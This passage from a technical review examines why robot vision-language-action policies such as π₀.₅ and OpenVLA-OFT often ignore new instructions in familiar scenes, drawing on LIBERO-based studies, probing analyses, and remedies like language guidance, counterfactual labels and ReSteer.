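OpenVLA-OFT had the worst results on LIBERO-CF. It touched the requested object in 4.7% of trials and completed the scene's usual task in 78.6%. The standard LIBERO tests may have hidden this fault because they never include unexpected instructions. That may explain why OpenVLA-OFT needed FiLM to follow instructions on a real robot but seemed not to need it in simulation.

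### Finding the new instruction inside the policy

Jiang and colleagues next tested whether the policies' hidden states still encode the name of the requested object. They averaged the hidden states at the instruction's tokens and trained a linear probe to identify the object. On held-out examples, the probe was almost always right for both π₀.₅ and GR00T N1.7, before and after fine-tuning on robot data. Yet the policies went for the requested object in at most 13% of trials.

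This test is easy to pass because the probe used the positions that hold the instruction, which contains the word "milk". With one fixed sentence and ten possible names, almost any network that hasn't erased the word will pass. Probing the vectors that directly produce the arm's movements would have shown more about how far information about the name travels through the network.

Some evidence suggests that the instruction reaches the action network. Like the diffusion version of T2DA, these policies refine random noise into an action over several steps. The team applied the policy's output layer to the hidden states at every layer of every step to get provisional actions. They kept the image and the noise fixed, changed the instruction, and measured the mean squared difference between the provisional actions. Naming another object in the scene changed the actions more than naming something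 absent, and an unrelated sentence changed them most.

The measure gives the size of a change but not its direction. An unrelated sentence describes nothing the arm could do, so the large change it caused can't be evidence that the policy was following the instruction. Measuring how far the provisional action moved towards the action for picking up the milk would have been more useful. The comparison also uses one successful trial per policy.

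Success rates also fell when the team replaced the whole instruction with a random sentence. π₀.₅'s success at the usual task dropped from 98.2% to 64.9% on LIBERO-Object and from 98.0% to 11.7% on LIBERO-Goal. Replacing only the nouns with random ones, such as "volcano", left success at 96.6% on LIBERO-Object. The 96.6% figure understates how much the nouns matter, because the team's list of words to replace includes "basket" and "butter" but not "milk", "ketchup", "soup", "juice" or "dressing", so half of the ten instructions would have kept the name of the target.

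The evidence from attention is weaker. In one example, the team changed the requested object from tomato sauce to BBQ sauce, but the attention from the words for the target stayed on the tomato sauce, and the arm picked that up. The team also estimated how much each kind of input contributes to the actions. In π₀.₅, the instruction's share was 26% to 28% on LIBERO, 10% on the real robot and about 2% on RoboTwin 2.0. The team calls this a weak contribution, but the LIBERO share is large for a dozen or so words alongside hundreds of visual tokens. The share seems to have been about the same across the LIBERO suites, although π₀.₅ needs the instruction far more on LIBERO-Goal than on the others. The share is therefore a poor guide to whether the instruction controls the arm.

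The comparison before and after fine-tuning is more informative. The team plotted π₀.₅'s vectors for all 60 combinations of scene and requested object. Before fine-tuning, the vectors grouped by object. Afterwards, they still did so in the first layer, but in the middle layers they grouped by scene. To measure the shift, the team broke the vectors down into 12 components and calculated how much of each component's variation only the scene could explain:

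U_scene = R²(scene and object) − R²(object alone)

R² is the share of the variation that a simple model can predict from the labels. From the second layer onwards, fine-tuning made all 12 components depend more on the scene and less on the object. This is what one would expect if the policy had learned to choose its target by recognising the scene. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't prove the change causes the failures. They did not swap features between runs and watch the arm, as Yin and Zhang did with paraphrases.

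### How a policy can leave a decodable word unused

A probe shows that the target object can be decoded from the text embeddings. Whether the policy uses that information depends on the weights it learned, and training may never have required it to.

Here is an invented example. Let s be +1 in the ketchup scene and −1 in the milk scene, and let t be +1 when the instruction names ketchup and −1 when it names milk. The correct action is +1 for reaching towards the ketchup and −1 for reaching towards the milk. Suppose the visual signal is three times as strong as the language signal, so that the policy computes

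a = w₁ · 3s + w₂ · t

In the training data, s and t are always equal, so any weights with 3w₁ + w₂ = 1 fit perfectly. Gradient descent starting from zero finds the smallest such weights, w₁ = 0.3 and w₂ = 0.1, which gives

a = 0.9s + 0.1t

If the instruction asks for milk in the ketchup scene, then s = 1 and t = −1, so the action is 0.8 and the arm reaches for the ketchup. A probe can still recover t without error, and the new instruction changed the action from 1.0 to 0.8. Both of Jiang and colleagues' main internal findings can therefore hold in a policy that nearly always takes the wrong object.

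Adding a single case of picking up the milk in the ketchup scene to the training data would fix the policy in this example. The only weights that fit would then be w₁ = 0 and w₂ = 1, and the policy would follow the instruction every time. A real policy is far more complicated and would need more than one added case, but the cause of the failure would be the same. The training data didn't determine whether the policy should rely on the scene or the sentence, and the scene was the stronger signal.

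### Ignored instructions in LIBERO-Plus

In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) altered LIBERO tasks in seven ways and were surprised to find that rewording the instruction was one of the least harmful changes. The policies might have been good at processing language, or they might not have been using it. To find out, the team gave OpenVLA-OFT a blank instruction, and its success on LIBERO-Object hardly changed. They also tested several policies with instructions that named a different object in the same scene. Success fell almost to zero, and the arm usually did the original task, for example picking up the alphabet soup when the instruction was to pick up the butter.

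OpenVLA-OFT completed 99.0% of the reworded LIBERO-Object tasks but only 53.2% of the reworded LIBERO-Goal tasks, so the wording mattered where the scene alone did not determine the task. Fei, Wang and colleagues first concluded that policies tend to ignore instructions completely, which is true of some scenes but too strong as a general claim. They left the claim out of the new abstract when they published the work at a computer vision conference (2026).

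Fang and colleagues measured the difference between suites by removing the instruction from policies that had trained with it:

| Policy, without an instruction | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 83.2% | 98.2% | 10.0% | 85.0% |
| π₀.₅ | 68.2% | 56.6% | 10.2% | 71.6% |
| π₀ | 28.0% | 26.8% | 3.4% | 15.6% |

The two policies that score about 10% on LIBERO-Goal do as well as a robot that picks one of the ten tasks at random. These results are consistent with those from policies retrained without language. They conflict with Fei and colleagues' report that a blank instruction seriously harmed OpenVLA-OFT only on the long tasks. Fang and colleagues' account is more plausible, since all ten LIBERO-Goal tasks share one scene.

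OpenVLA-OFT scored highest without an instruction and was the least likely to touch a newly requested object. Of the other two policies, π₀.₅ scored far higher than π₀ without an instruction, but it touched the requested object slightly more often, in 30.8% of LIBERO-CF trials compared with 28.8% for π₀.

### When in an episode the instruction matters

Even on LIBERO-Goal, a policy can act on the scene instead of the instruction once the arm is moving. Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026) point out in *ReSteer* that every ordinary demonstration has one instruction from start to finish. The first few movements may depend on it, but once the arm is halfway to the oven, the image and the arm's position are enough to predict the next movement. Training on such data therefore does little to make the policy keep using the instruction.

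One test of this was to change the instruction partway through a task. On LIBERO-Goal, three VLAs (π₀.₅, OpenVLA-OFT and MolmoAct) each completed over 90% of tasks from the normal start. After a switch to another of the ten tasks, π₀.₅ completed 40%, OpenVLA-OFT 25% and MolmoAct 30%. These failures are more striking than those with unusual objects because the policies had already learned the new tasks in the same scene. Some of the failures may come from awkward arm positions that the policy had never had to recover from, rather than from ignoring the new instruction.

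To find where a policy ignores language without running thousands of trials, Chen, Tian and colleagues estimate the conditional mutual information between the action A and the instruction L in a given state s:

I(A; L | s) = H(A | s) − H(A | s, L)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. If "open the drawer" always makes the arm pull and "close the drawer" always makes it push, and both instructions are equally likely, knowing the instruction removes one bit of uncertainty about the motion. If the arm pulls in both cases, knowing the instruction removes none. Across several policies, this quantity had a correlation of 0.74 with success after a switch. A low value shows that the policy can't be following instructions in that state. A high value doesn't prove that the policy is following them, because an arm that pushed when told to open and pulled when told to close would also get one bit.

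In *When Does Language Matter?*, Dong, Han and colleagues (2026) translated LIBERO's instructions into nine other languages, which lowered the average success of OpenVLA-OFT and π₀.₅ by 32 to 46 percentage points. With French instructions, OpenVLA-OFT still completed 97.6% of LIBERO-Object tasks but only 15.2% of LIBERO-Goal tasks, so it failed mainly where it had to use the text.

At each step, they compared how strongly the predicted action responded to small changes in the language tokens and in the visual tokens. Language had most of its influence at a limited number of steps. Of 100 sampled failures, 53 first went irrecoverably wrong while the arm was moving towards its target and 18 during the grasp. This fits the idea that an instruction mainly selects the object and the camera image guides most of what follows.

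### Strengthening the instruction during a trial

Fang and colleagues' remedy leaves the trained policy as it is and exaggerates the effect of the instruction, much as the diffusion version of T2DA does. At each step, they predict one action with the instruction and one without it, and combine them:

a = a_without + ω · (a_with − a_without)

With ω = 1, this gives the ordinary policy. The prediction without language can come from the same policy with its instruction removed, or from a separate policy trained on images alone. In the ketchup example, the image-only policy would output 1.0 and the full policy 0.8. Setting ω to 1.5 gives 0.7, and the arm would move towards the milk only if ω were above 5.

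Fang and colleagues used a value of 1.5 for π₀.₅, since larger values made the movements less accurate. With a separate image-only policy, π₀.₅ touched the requested object in 46.3% of LIBERO-CF trials, up from 30.8%, and completed the requested task in 21.7%, up from 13.2%. It still did the scene's usual task in 36.2% of trials, down from 60.9%. The method helped OpenVLA-OFT much less, raising its success from 0.4% to 2.1%, presumably because language had so little effect for the method to amplify. On real robots, success with π₀.₅ rose by 17.2 points on average. All of these tests changed the target or the task in a familiar scene, so they measure whether the policy follows the new instruction.

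### Adding data in which the scene isn't enough

Changing the training data deals with the cause more directly. In real scenes with 20 demonstrations of the usual task, Fang and colleagues added up to two demonstrations of each alternative. These are the total successes on four alternative tasks, with ten trials each:

| Demonstrations of each alternative task | π₀.₅ | π₀.₅ with guidance |
|---|---|---|
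| 0 | 3 of 40 | 8 of 40 |
| 1 | 8 of 40 | 20 of 40 |
| 2 | 22 of 40 | 30 of 40 |

Two demonstrations helped more than the guidance alone, even though the usual task still had ten times as many. Some of the gain probably came from training on the new movements rather than from following the instruction more closely. But two of the tasks, picking up the left or right cup instead of an identical one in the middle, needed almost no new skill, and π₀.₅ never succeeded at either without demonstrations of them.

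Collecting such demonstrations for every object in every scene would be slow, so *CAST* and ReSteer generate the extra data. *CAST* (2025) adds counterfactual labels, which pair an observation from an existing recording with a different instruction and a matching action. In manipulation scenes with distracting objects, where the task was no longer clear from the image, a policy trained this way succeeded twice as often as one trained on the original labels. The policy trained on the original labels often wavered between two plausible actions, such as putting something in the pot or on the cloth. These scenes are a good test of whether the instruction determines which action the policy takes, but a milder one than requiring it to override a habit learned in that scene.

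ReSteer generates the missing switches between tasks by taking a state from the middle of one task, finding a state at a similar stage of another, and moving the arm between them in a straight line. It adds the resulting trajectory to the training data with the second task's instruction. The policy then trains further on its own successful switches. On LIBERO-Goal, this raised success after a change of instruction by about 11 points. A version that added only the opening movements of each switch, in the style of *CAST*, helped less.

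On a real robot in a kitchen scene, Chen, Tian and colleagues report that success after a task switch was 7% for the original π₀.₅, 33% after ordinary fine-tuning and 73% with ReSteer. The five individual switches they list average 24%, 40% and 84%, so the size of the gain is uncertain, but the order is the same. Several of these switches required the robot to leave one object for another, such as dropping the tea bag task to pick up a bowl. The robot had already practised every new task in that kitchen, so we don't know whether ReSteer would help with an object the robot had never handled there.

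Dong and colleagues' remedy for translated instructions has not been tested this way. It pulls the policy's hidden state towards the most similar states from English training trajectories at steps where language seems to matter. This raised π₀.₅'s average success in the nine languages from 57.5% to 81.1%. Correcting every step gave 80.5%, so choosing which steps to correct added little. But the most similar English states may come from the scene's usual task, in which case the method would help when the user wants that task and make it even harder to get the milk in the ketchup scene.
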